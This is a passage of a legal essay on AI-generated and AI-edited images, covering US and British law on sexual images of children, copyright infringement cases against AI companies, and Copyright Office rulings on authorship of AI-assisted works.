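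The disagreement rarely changes the result for someone who sends an altered image to others, but it could matter for someone who keeps the image private. In the Eighth Circuit, prosecutors would have to show that punishing possession is necessary to protect a child who may never learn that the image exists. Even the Fifth Circuit left open whether a defendant could claim the home privacy that *Stanley* protects, because Mecham hadn't raised the point. Jason (2025) argues in the *Alabama Law Review* that these images violate a child's human dignity whether or not the child finds out about them. That argument would justify punishing private possession better than emotional harm does, but courts have so far relied mainly on emotional and reputational harm.

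The Sixth Circuit has sided with the Second and Fifth in a civil suit over images made by a defence lawyer, Dean Boland. He altered stock photographs of children into sexual images to show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fakes. He displayed them in courtrooms in Ohio and Oklahoma, according to the Northern District of Ohio's *Lora v. Boland*. The suit was brought on behalf of the children, who would not have become the subjects of sexual images if he had used invented faces.

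AI editing also complicates the Eighth Circuit's distinction. The court's cases involved a child's face placed on an adult's body or another child's, but a generator can put the face on a body that belongs to no real person. No child is abused in making that picture, so the Eighth Circuit would presumably treat it like Anderson's, although the effect on the child whose face is shown is the same in all three kinds.

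### United States v. Anderegg

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) describes a Wisconsin prosecution over images made from text prompts. The government alleges that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of young children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta reported the account in October 2023. The government concedes that the images don't depict an actual child and can't be linked to one.

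Prosecutors therefore used the obscenity offence and charged him with production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, in February 2025 according to Newser, and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal.

The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's case involved interstate commerce, because his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software. The court answered that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. It also rejected the suggestion that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults, because that decision was based on the privacy of the home.

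The remaining question was whether *Osborne*'s exception for images of real children should extend to images of invented ones. The government repeated the arguments that had failed in 2002, about seduction, encouragement, the market and proof. The Supreme Court had left open the possibility of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government hadn't supplied evidence of one. The judges looked at the research themselves and found it inconclusive. In one government study, 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence, but this doesn't show that the images caused that conduct.

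The ruling holds the statute unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg's possession at home, and he still faces the other charges. It may protect few people who make such images with AI, because generating an image also counts as producing it, and production is a separate charge that the appeal didn't test. Receiving obscene images from someone else is also a crime. The right to possess them matters mainly when prosecutors can't prove how they got onto the owner's computer.

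| Image | May Congress ban it even if it isn't obscene? | May Congress ban possession at home? |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of a real child's abuse | Yes | Yes, under *Osborne* |
| A photograph altered to show an identifiable child | Yes in the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits; in the Eighth, where the ban passes strict scrutiny | Not settled; the Fifth Circuit left a privacy defence open |
| An invented child, obscene | Doesn't arise | Not in the Seventh Circuit, on the facts of *Anderegg* |
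| An invented child, not obscene | No, under the 2002 decision | No |

The government's usual 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case ended on 23 November, unless it obtained an extension or sought a rehearing. It is unclear whether the government has asked for review. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, urged the Court to clarify the law. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, had earlier argued that AI images produced at scale at least justify re-examining the reasons behind the 2002 decision.

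### Whether the 2002 reasoning still works

In a concurring opinion, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces, two of the three judges in *Anderegg* also asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Researchers have found hundreds of child abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators. If developers or users want such images for training, the judges suggest, AI pictures could increase demand for real abuse instead of replacing it. The justices had no reason to consider this possibility in 2002.

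This is a serious challenge to the idea that no child is involved, but it has weaknesses as a reason to ban the output. A model learns from an enormous number of pictures, and usually nobody can trace an output to a particular child. It can also combine what it learned from unrelated lawful photographs, so an abusive output doesn't prove that the training data contained abuse images. Developers who collected the dataset from the web didn't pay anyone to make more abuse images. The argument is much stronger against someone who deliberately gathers abuse images to fine-tune a model, but possessing those images is already a crime, even at home.

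A parent may also reasonably resent that an ordinary family photograph in the training data contributed, even slightly, to a model that can make sexual images. But if that counted as involving a real child, nearly every realistic picture of a child from such a model would count too, even an innocent one. The requirement that a child be recognisable gives courts something they can examine.

The problem of proof has changed more since 2002. Justice Thomas agreed with the result that year partly because no defendant had yet escaped conviction by claiming that real images were computer-generated. He suggested that the government might have a compelling interest in banning a narrow category of lawful images if technology ever made existing laws unenforceable. The concurring judges in *Anderegg* wrote that, according to some experts, technology may already have done so. They also cited a warning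 that offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-generated images.

Investigators face a related problem before any trial. Suppose a team can look for the child in 100 images a month and can't tell which images are real. If the share of AI-generated images rises from 10% to 60%, the number of searches for real children falls from 90 a month to 40. Because this harms children in danger, it is a better argument for banning AI-generated images than the claim that they might encourage abuse.

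But this argument supports a ban on distribution more than a ban on private possession. An image that never leaves its maker's laptop doesn't reach the national reporting centre or prompt a search for a child. It adds to investigators' work only if police search the laptop, and then other files may show where the image came from. In the Springfield case, investigators had more than the pictures to rely on, because computer data showed that the defendant had used an AI website.

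### The free-speech reply

People can defend the 2002 decision without thinking the images have any value. In the ACLU's statement, the lawyer Ann Brick objected that the 1996 law punished the expression of ideas instead of the abuse of children. The Cato Institute read the decision as reaffirming the traditional view that child pornography is illegal because people abuse actual children to produce it. If the law didn't require the abuse of an actual child, the government could ban other speech because it resembles something harmful or might give somebody a bad idea.

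The reply is persuasive against a vague phrase such as "appears to be", which threatened films with adult actors, but less so against a ban confined to obscene, photorealistic images of young children, which wouldn't threaten any version of *Romeo and Juliet*. The remaining objection to such a ban is the principle in *Stanley* that the state can't punish people for what they look at alone at home. That principle doesn't require the government to ignore harm to real children, because it can still prosecute people who show the images to a child, as it alleges Anderegg did. If the Supreme Court revisits the question, better evidence on whether private use leads to abuse would help more than another argument about realism.

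The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so OpenAI can refuse all sexual content involving minors whether or not the user supplied it.

### Pseudo-photographs in British law

England and Wales have avoided most of these difficulties since 1994, when Parliament added *pseudo-photographs* to the Protection of Children Act 1978. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Making or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is a crime on the same terms as for a real photograph, and a separate 1988 Act covers possession, including at home. Prosecutors don't have to show that the child exists. The law treats the image as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives, even if the person is invented and has no actual age.

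Under these rules, Anderegg's alleged images would be illegal to possess in London even if he had never shown them to anyone. An offender also can't escape liability by claiming that a photograph is AI-generated, because the offence covers both. British law protects free expression too, but Parliament may place proportionate restrictions on it, so the law can ban images that have no actual victim. The drawback is that courts can imprison someone for a picture that harmed no identifiable child.

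British law still treats editing differently when the result no longer looks like a photograph. Since 2008, the 1978 Act has counted a tracing or other image derived from a photograph as a photograph. A sexual drawing of a child from the artist's imagination falls under a separate offence, created in 2009, with a lower maximum sentence. Two identical line drawings can therefore lead to different charges if only one was derived from a photograph.

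## Copyright infringement when the supplied work belongs to someone else

Copyright protects whoever made a picture, whereas laws on intimate images and child abuse protect the people it shows. If a professional photographer took the portrait of the woman in the garden, the photographer normally owns the copyright, even if the woman paid for the session, so her consent to an edit isn't enough.

### Copying and adapting

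The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, including the rights to copy it and to prepare derivative works. A *derivative work* is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation, film version or abridgment. The Act's definition also covers any other form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted".

An AI edit can involve both the right to copy and the right to make derivative works. Uploading the portrait puts a copy on the company's server, and the output may be a second copy or, if it changes enough, a derivative work. Infringement depends on whether the result keeps a substantial part of the photographer's creative choices, such as the framing and lighting, and not just the subject, since anyone may photograph or paint a woman in a garden. The same test applies even though a diffusion model builds every pixel from noise, just as it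 applies to a painter who copies a photograph by hand and makes every brushstroke.

An image-to-image editor set to a strength of 0.1 keeps nearly all of those choices. At 1.0 it keeps almost none, so the output is very unlikely to infringe the rights in the uploaded portrait, although uploading the portrait still made a copy.

Translation appears both on OpenAI's list of what a model may do with supplied text and in the Act's definition of a derivative work. Summarising, also on OpenAI's list, is close to abridgment, which the definition includes too. The transformation exception therefore covers work that often needs the copyright owner's permission. OpenAI can lift its own safety rules for such work, but it can't grant that permission.

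### Transformative use as a defence

*Transformative use* differs in meaning from "transformed" in that definition. A person who transforms a novel into a film needs permission because the film is a derivative work. A transformative use has a new purpose or character, which helps a defendant who had no permission. It is part of *fair use*, a defence that American courts decide by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

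The Supreme Court adopted the idea of transformative use in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), drawing on an article by Pierre Leval, a federal judge. The rap group 2 Live Crew had turned Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" into a crude parody. The Court asked whether the new song merely replaced the original or added something with a further purpose or different character. A parody can pass this test because it has to borrow from the song it mocks. Later defendants took the Court's language about new expression and meaning much further, arguing that it was enough for a work to look sufficiently different.

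### Warhol's portraits of Prince

The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid $400 to use Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration, then used the same photograph for 15 more works that the licence didn't cover. His silkscreens cropped the picture to Prince's head, flattened the shading and added unnatural colours. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put an orange silkscreen on the cover of a commemorative issue, and Goldsmith received no money or credit.

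The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first fair-use factor favoured Goldsmith. She licensed photographs of Prince to magazines, and the foundation had licensed a picture of Prince to a magazine, so the two uses had substantially the same purpose, and both were commercial. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning by presenting Prince as an icon of celebrity. The majority answered that film adaptations of novels usually add new meaning too, and that if this were enough, authors would lose much of their right to control derivative works. Warhol also didn't need this particular photograph in the way a parodist needs a particular song, because the orange portrait didn't comment on Goldsmith's work.

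Justice Kagan, dissenting, accused the majority of ignoring what Warhol had added. She argued that a magazine editor choosing a cover would not have treated the photograph and the silkscreen as interchangeable, and that artists have always built on earlier art. Her account of how art develops is fair, but it better supports letting Warhol make the silkscreen than letting his foundation license it to a magazine without paying Goldsmith. The majority ruled only on the 2016 licence, not on whether Warhol was entitled to make the pictures or whether a museum may hang them.

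### A restyled portrait and a summarised article

Suppose a user copies the garden portrait from the photographer's website, has an AI tool turn it into a watercolour, and sells the result to a magazine for a profile of the woman. This is very close to the Warhol case. The photographer could have sold the magazine the original, and the watercolour serves the same purpose, so the new style would do little to help the user's defence.

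The result could change if the same watercolour were used differently. An art teacher might show it beside the original to explain how colour affects mood, which is a different purpose and takes no sale from the photographer. If the woman hung it in her hallway, the use wouldn't be commercial, but it might replace a print that the photographer sells, so a court would have to weigh the factors against each other. The AI tool receives the same photograph and instruction in every case, so it can't judge a defence that depends on what the user does with the picture afterwards.

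Summarizing a news article is usually safer, because copyright doesn't protect facts. A two-sentence summary in new words may copy nothing the newspaper owns, so the user would need no defence. The risk grows as the summary gets longer and follows the article's structure and phrasing more closely. Summarizing fiction is riskier because the author invented the events. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against a guidebook that retold episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in great detail.

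A website that publishes long AI summaries so that its readers don't have to visit the newspaper also serves much the same purpose as the newspaper. The issue has arisen in the European Union too, although it has no general fair-use defence like America's. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's responses infringe copyright in news articles. The court doesn't have to follow that advice.

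### An uploaded photograph of a diving dog

A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the copy contains protected expression. Copying is easy to prove when the work was uploaded, but a German case shows that the claimant can still lose on the question of protected expression.

The claimant was a photographer who specialises in dogs diving for toys. According to Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo*, a dog school operator who had once worked with her uploaded one of her pictures to an AI system and published the result on his website, which also showed a diving dog but in a comic style. She applied for a preliminary injunction, a fast court order that comes before any full trial, and lost. The higher regional court in Düsseldorf upheld the decision on 2 April 2026.

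The lower court had treated the new picture as a free adaptation, which German law permits. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* explains that the higher court disagreed, because a free adaptation must itself qualify for copyright and the new picture didn't. The higher court still found no infringement, because the dog-school operator had taken only the motif of a dog reaching underwater for a red toy, and not the photographer's perspective, framing, sharpness or lighting.

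German courts had previously compared the overall impression of two pictures. According to heise online's *AI images in copyright law*, the judges instead identified the photographer's creative choices one by one and checked whether each still appeared in the second picture. *Copyright liability for AI-outputs* (Duhanic, 2026) connects the ruling with *Mio/konektra*, a decision of the EU's highest court on how to judge copying.

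This method suits AI edits because a tool can precisely keep some features of an upload and replace others. It also means the Düsseldorf decision gives less freedom to restyle photographs than it may appear to. The comic dog differed from the original in perspective, anatomy and movement. A filter that turned the same photograph into a watercolour but kept its angle, framing and light would probably have infringed. The photographer had also tried to stop distribution of the new picture, so the dispute wasn't mainly about the copy the operator made by uploading her photograph.

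### Proving copying when there was no upload

When a user only types a prompt, the request doesn't contain the claimant's work, so the claimant has to show that the model learned the work and reproduced it.

With text, length can settle the question of coincidence. If $p_i$ is the chance that a writer who doesn't know a song would pick the same $i$-th word, given the words before it, the chance of matching $n$ words in a row is

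$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose each word has a one-in-five chance of matching, which is a generous estimate. A four-word phrase would then match once in 625 attempts, so a match that short proves very little. Thirty words would match about once in $10^{21}$ attempts.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, relied on this sort of evidence against OpenAI: simple prompts had made ChatGPT return the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI said its models don't store particular texts and only generate words by probability. The regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA in November 2025, finding that ChatGPT could not have produced such long and complex lyrics by chance, according to RTTNews' *German court rules against OpenAI for using song lyrics without license*.

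The court also held that the model itself contained copies. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary of the case, explains that the judges thought it irrelevant that the model stored the lyrics as probability values, because users could get the words back out. The court refused to apply an exception for text and data mining, which in its view allows copying only for analysis. OpenAI has to pay damages, but the amount has not been settled, and the case is now before Munich's higher regional court.

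The same regional court ruled against the music generator Suno in 2026. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that Suno may no longer produce close imitations of six German songs without permission. The court compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

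The comparison between a model and an MP3 file works for a song that the model can reproduce on request, but it doesn't cover the many works that leave only faint traces in a model. An MP3 file contains a whole song by design, whereas a model memorises only some works, so a claimant has to show copying for each song.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London over millions of photographs that it said Stability had scraped for training. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped most of its copyright case before judgment. It dropped the claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped the claim that outputs infringed because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty most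 of what it could have won. The judgment mentions that a prompt for Stable Diffusion may be written text or a "seed" image, but no court had to decide whether outputs from either kind infringed.

Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. The judge accepted that the import rules can apply to something intangible (SCL, *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*), but rejected the claim. She described the model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" it had learnt, not as a store of photographs (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

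The conflict between the Munich decisions and this one is real but narrower than the direct contradiction The Freelance sees, because Getty never alleged that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, while GEMA persuaded the Munich judges that the lyrics were in the model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken its case to the Court of Appeal, which has apparently not yet ruled.

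Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. later brought a similar suit that the court has joined to theirs. The studios' best evidence is the model's output, because text prompts produced recognisable versions of characters such as Darth Vader, which are much harder to explain as coincidence than a generic picture of a smiling family. To show how the characters got into the model, the studios need evidence that only Midjourney has. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing it over. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the pictures and video used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. The photographer in Düsseldorf didn't need such evidence, because everyone knew which picture the dog-school operator had uploaded.

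Midjourney also wants evidence from the studios, and Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, describes the company as adamant that they reveal how they use AI internally. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to disclose some data on their AI use but refused Midjourney's broader requests. A studio can use AI in its own films and still object to somebody else's pictures of its characters, though the disclosures might embarrass it.

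| Case | Evidence of copying | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The diving dog (Düsseldorf) | The defendant uploaded the photograph | The photographer lost her request for an injunction |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich) | Simple prompts returned song lyrics | GEMA won; the appeal is pending |
| GEMA v. Suno (Munich) | Outputs closely imitated six songs | GEMA won in the regional court |
| Getty v. Stability AI (London) | Getty dropped its claims on training and outputs | Getty lost on the model itself and has appealed |
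| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney (California) | Outputs show famous characters; the studios are to receive the training data | The parties are still gathering evidence |

American artists face an even longer wait in their class action against Stability, Midjourney and two other companies, the first of its kind over image generators. The hearing that could decide major parts of the case is now set for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

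### Whether the user or the service is liable

A user who uploads another person's work without permission, and has no defence such as fair use, is the obvious person to sue. In the United States, such a user is liable even if they honestly thought the picture was free to use, though an honest mistake can reduce the damages. These usually run from $750 to $30,000 for each registered work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. Few owners will sue an individual over a watercolour hung at home, so they have a strong incentive to look for a company with more money.

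Section 230, which may protect xAI in some of the Grok lawsuits, doesn't help an AI company here because it excludes intellectual property claims. The company may argue that the user made the copy. American courts generally find someone directly infringed copyright only if they did something that caused the copying. In a 2008 case about recorders that a cable company ran for its customers, a federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. An image tool also acts on the user's command, but it produces something new, whereas the cable company's machines only recorded a programme. A court might well therefore treat the AI company as a maker of the result.

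In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics its model produced, because the users' prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. That reasoning is convincing when a user types only the name of a song, but much weaker when a user pastes in the entire lyrics and asks for a French translation, because that user chose the song and supplied every protected word.

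An owner can also sue a company for contributing to a user's infringement, but the Supreme Court made this much harder in March 2026. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued an internet provider over its customers' file sharing. A monitoring company had told the provider about more than 160,000 suspected infringements, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Court held that the provider must have intended the infringement, and that knowing about it was not enough. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that an owner can show intent only if the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement". Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other ways to hold a provider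 liable, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

In *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, Knobbe Martens says the Court's ruling could affect generative AI services, and Midjourney is already relying on it to try to narrow the studios' copyright case. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios respond that Midjourney has misread the ruling, which they say still allows claims of deliberately promoting infringement. It is unclear whether the court hearing the Midjourney case has decided this question.

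A general photo editor is not tailored to infringement, since most people use it on their own pictures. Under *Cox*, a photographer would have to show something like an advertisement that invited users to copy professional portraits without paying. But *Cox* concerned a company that only carried other people's files. It doesn't protect a company if a court finds that it made the infringing picture itself.

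The fairest way to divide responsibility is by where the protected material came from. If the user uploaded it, the user should normally be responsible. If the user typed a few words and the model supplied Darth Vader from its training, the company is more to blame. A single output can contain material from both sources, as when someone uploads a photograph of their son and asks the model to add Darth Vader beside him.

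This gives an AI company more reason to worry about generation than about editing, since a user who wants a pirated photograph edited supplies the protected work. The reverse is true of fake nudes, where the edit itself wrongs the person depicted.

### Assuming that users have the rights

OpenAI tells its models to assume that users may lawfully use what they supply. This assumption makes more sense if it means that the requested use is probably lawful than if it means that the user owns the work. Users often don't own what they supply, and many people wrongly believe that they own photographs they posed for. Someone who pastes in a newspaper article for a summary rarely owns it, but the summary may still be lawful.

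In that form it is a sensible default. Copyright arises automatically, so there is no complete register that a model could search. A model can't tell from a photograph whether its owner has licensed it, or whether the person in it consented to an edit. Even a perfect match with a picture agency's catalogue would not show whether the user had paid. If a service asked for proof, honest users would have to look for receipts and contracts that many never received, and dishonest users could lie.

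The assumption also protects OpenAI. The overview of its 2025 Model Spec lists shielding the company from legal and reputational harm among the document's aims. A user's promise may help the company recover its losses from that user, but it gives the photographer nothing and doesn't prevent a court from holding the company liable.

OpenAI allows transformation mainly because the user already has the content, but this reason is weaker for copyright than for most dangerous information. A reader who owns an English novel doesn't have a German translation of it. The author may be planning to sell the German rights, and a complete AI translation posted online could compete with the authorized edition. The right to control derivative works exists partly to protect such markets, which a translation can damage even though it adds no new ideas.

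A service can edit supplied work by default and still refuse when there are clear signs that the user lacks permission. According to the Getty judgment, the pictures on Getty's websites carry a watermark, and customers get a clean version only by buying a licence. Uploading a watermarked Getty photograph and asking the tool to remove the mark is therefore strong evidence that the user has no licence, and the tool should refuse. It should also refuse to translate a new novel for a user who admits to planning to sell the translation without authorisation. A request to make the colours of an unmarked portrait warmer provides no comparable evidence, and refusing it would mostly inconvenience people editing pictures they are allowed to use.

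## Copyright ownership of work edited with AI

A user can edit a picture without infringing anybody's copyright and still not own the result. Suppose the photographer who took the garden portrait has an AI tool move the woman to a railway platform in Lisbon, and a travel company copies the new picture for an advertisement. The photographer owns the original portrait, but whether they can object to the company copying the platform depends on how much of the new picture a human made.

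In the United States, the Copyright Office usually assesses AI-assisted work before any court does, because registration lets owners enforce their rights in court. The Office explained its approach in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025). Its test, as summarised in the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), requires a human author to have "determined sufficient expressive elements". The test doesn't mention uploads, but they matter a great deal in practice.

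### Works with no human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and applied in 2019 to register one of its pictures, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named the machine as the sole author and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine", according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the appeals court for the District of Columbia in 2025. The appeals judges reasoned that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights can pass to a widow or children.

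On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The denial ended Thaler's case but didn't endorse the appeals court's reasoning. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that the justices can still consider the human authorship requirement in another case.

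Thaler's application also did not raise the more common problem, because he claimed no creative part in the picture. Most people who use an image tool contribute something, even if only a one-sentence prompt.

### Why a prompt isn't enough

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, and in the Office's view a prompt conveys the idea while the AI system determines how it is expressed.

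To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for an image of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified fog, lighting, framing and "highly detailed wood". The image included the glasses and pipe but not the wood. Gemini filled in details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat when the Office ran it again.

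The Copyright Office's view of AI prompts draws on disputes over commissioned work. In one, a man gave a printer a set of maps and detailed instructions for combining them. The court considered him the author because the printer's work was mechanical and left his expression unchanged. In another, a woman told programmers what her employer's software should do, and the court held that she was not an author of the program. The Office thinks someone who types a prompt is more like the woman than the man.

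The U.S. Copyright Office's evidence about varying results is weaker than it looks. Midjourney lets users fix the seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time. Fixing the seed doesn't make users authors, because a user who gets the same cat twice still hasn't chosen how the picture depicts it, so variation isn't the real problem. The Office accepts this elsewhere in its report, where it treats the degree of human control as more important than predictability.

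Better models therefore only partly weaken the Office's argument. A current system would probably include the wood, but no prompt describes everything in a picture, so the model still supplies the rest. The Office left open the possibility that prompts will one day give users enough control. It also warned that systems that automatically rewrite prompts, as ChatGPT did for the DALL·E 3 image model, could reduce that control.

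### Drawings, recordings and photographs that the user supplies

People keep the copyright in any of their own work that remains perceptible in an AI system's output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand, then gave the drawing to an image model with a prompt for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head. The result, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, and the arrangement of the stems, rosebuds and leaves. The model added realistic lips and petals, along with light and shadow.

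In March 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office registered a picture made with AI from a human's drawing, but limited the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that was clearly perceptible and separable from the rest. A competitor could presumably imitate the lighting legally, but not the arrangement of the rose stems. The drawing counted for more than a prompt because it already contained expression. A drawing largely fixes the composition, which the words "a face with roses" would leave to the model.

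The same principle applies to text. If an author has a chatbot change a story from first person to third, most of the author's plot and phrasing should remain, along with the copyright in them.

However, uploading a work to an AI tool doesn't by itself make the output registrable. The creator of *Suryast* supplied a photograph and had an app repaint it in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In December 2023, the Office's Review Board upheld a refusal to register the result, finding that the applicant had too little control over what the app produced. Unlike *Rose Enigma*, *Suryast* didn't clearly show the work its applicant had supplied. The photographer keeps the rights in the original photograph, but those rights protect less of the edited image as the edit replaces more of the original.

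The Office was more generous to the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. James Dupré sang the vocal for the song "Where That Came From", and an AI model trained on Travis's earlier recordings converted it into Travis's voice while keeping Dupré's phrasing and dynamics. The Office registered the recording because it considered the AI a tool that generated no expression of its own. Since the model produced the sound of Travis's voice, the Office must have cared more about who made the expressive choices than about what produced the sound. By the same reasoning, a photographer who has AI brighten a portrait should lose no copyright protection, even if the AI rebuilds every pixel.

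### Arranging and repainting generated pictures

A month before *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova had less success with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book. They wrote the text, generated the pictures with Midjourney, then cropped them and arranged them into panels. Kashtanova said this took "hundreds or thousands" of prompts and some editing by hand, according to Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023).

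The Office originally registered the comic without any limit. In February 2023 it replaced that registration with one covering the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the words and pictures. In its letter, quoted in Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, the Office excluded the Midjourney images because no human had authored them. Under American copyright law, other people may therefore be free to copy a single picture from the comic, but not to reprint its pages.

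The copyright claim for "A Single Piece of American Cheese" applied the idea of arrangement to the parts of a single picture. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, started with an AI-generated face that looked like stained glass. He then made about 35 edits by inpainting, each time choosing among the model's replacements for one area, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025). Invoke claimed rights only in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, not in the parts themselves.

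The Office refused the application in August 2024. It reversed that decision after seeing a video of the process and finding "a sufficient amount of human original authorship", according to Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling*. It registered the work on 30 January 2025, a day after publishing its report. In *Cheese and AI*, Patry (2025) remarked that the first and final pictures might not look very different and that the changes took only ten minutes. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) describes the registration as partly an advertisement, since Keirsey was using his own company's product. Invoke designed the application to satisfy the Office's guidance, so its success is little evidence of how an ordinary user's edits would fare.

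| Work | What people supplied | What the AI system added | What the Office registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Recent Entrance to Paradise | Nothing creative, according to the application | The picture | Nothing |
| Zarya of the Dawn | Text, prompts, and the choice and layout of pictures | The pictures | The text, and the selection and arrangement |
| Rose Enigma | A hand-drawn illustration and a prompt | Realistic features, light and shadow | The parts of the drawing that remained visible |
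| Suryast | A photograph and an instruction about style | A repainted version | Nothing |
| Where That Came From | A sung performance and Travis's earlier recordings | The sound of Travis's voice | The recording |
| A Single Piece of American Cheese | The choice of areas to replace and of replacements to keep | The starting picture and the replacements | The selection and arrangement of the parts |

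Keirsey drew none of the picture by hand, so ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement?* (2025) objects that the Office has drawn an artificial line between ordinary prompts and inpainting prompts. The Office's best answer is that a mask lets the user decide where each element goes and keep everything outside the mask unchanged. The Office also generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements, so adding a hat to a generated portrait is unlikely to be enough.

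### Whether 624 prompts can amount to control

Jason Allen is challenging the U.S. Copyright Office's position on prompts in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a state art competition in 2022. According to the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times and received four pictures each time. He had the program make variations of one he liked, chose one of those, corrected details in Photoshop and increased the resolution.

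The Copyright Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney picture. He declined, so the Office refused the whole application. He also wouldn't reveal his prompts, comparing it to explaining a magic trick, although they could have helped him show how closely his instructions determined the result.

Allen sued in September 2024. He asked for judgment in his favour on 25 August 2025, and Professor Edward Lee filed a supporting brief the next month, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The court has apparently not ruled yet.

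Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, which has never prevented photographers from being authors, even when they benefit from luck. A publishers' association had earlier told the Office that someone who revises prompts until the output matches what they want is like a painter who keeps dabbing paint on a canvas. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that sufficiently detailed prompts should make the user an author. The painter comparison has some force because people revising prompts look at each result and change the words that produced the wrong colour or mood.

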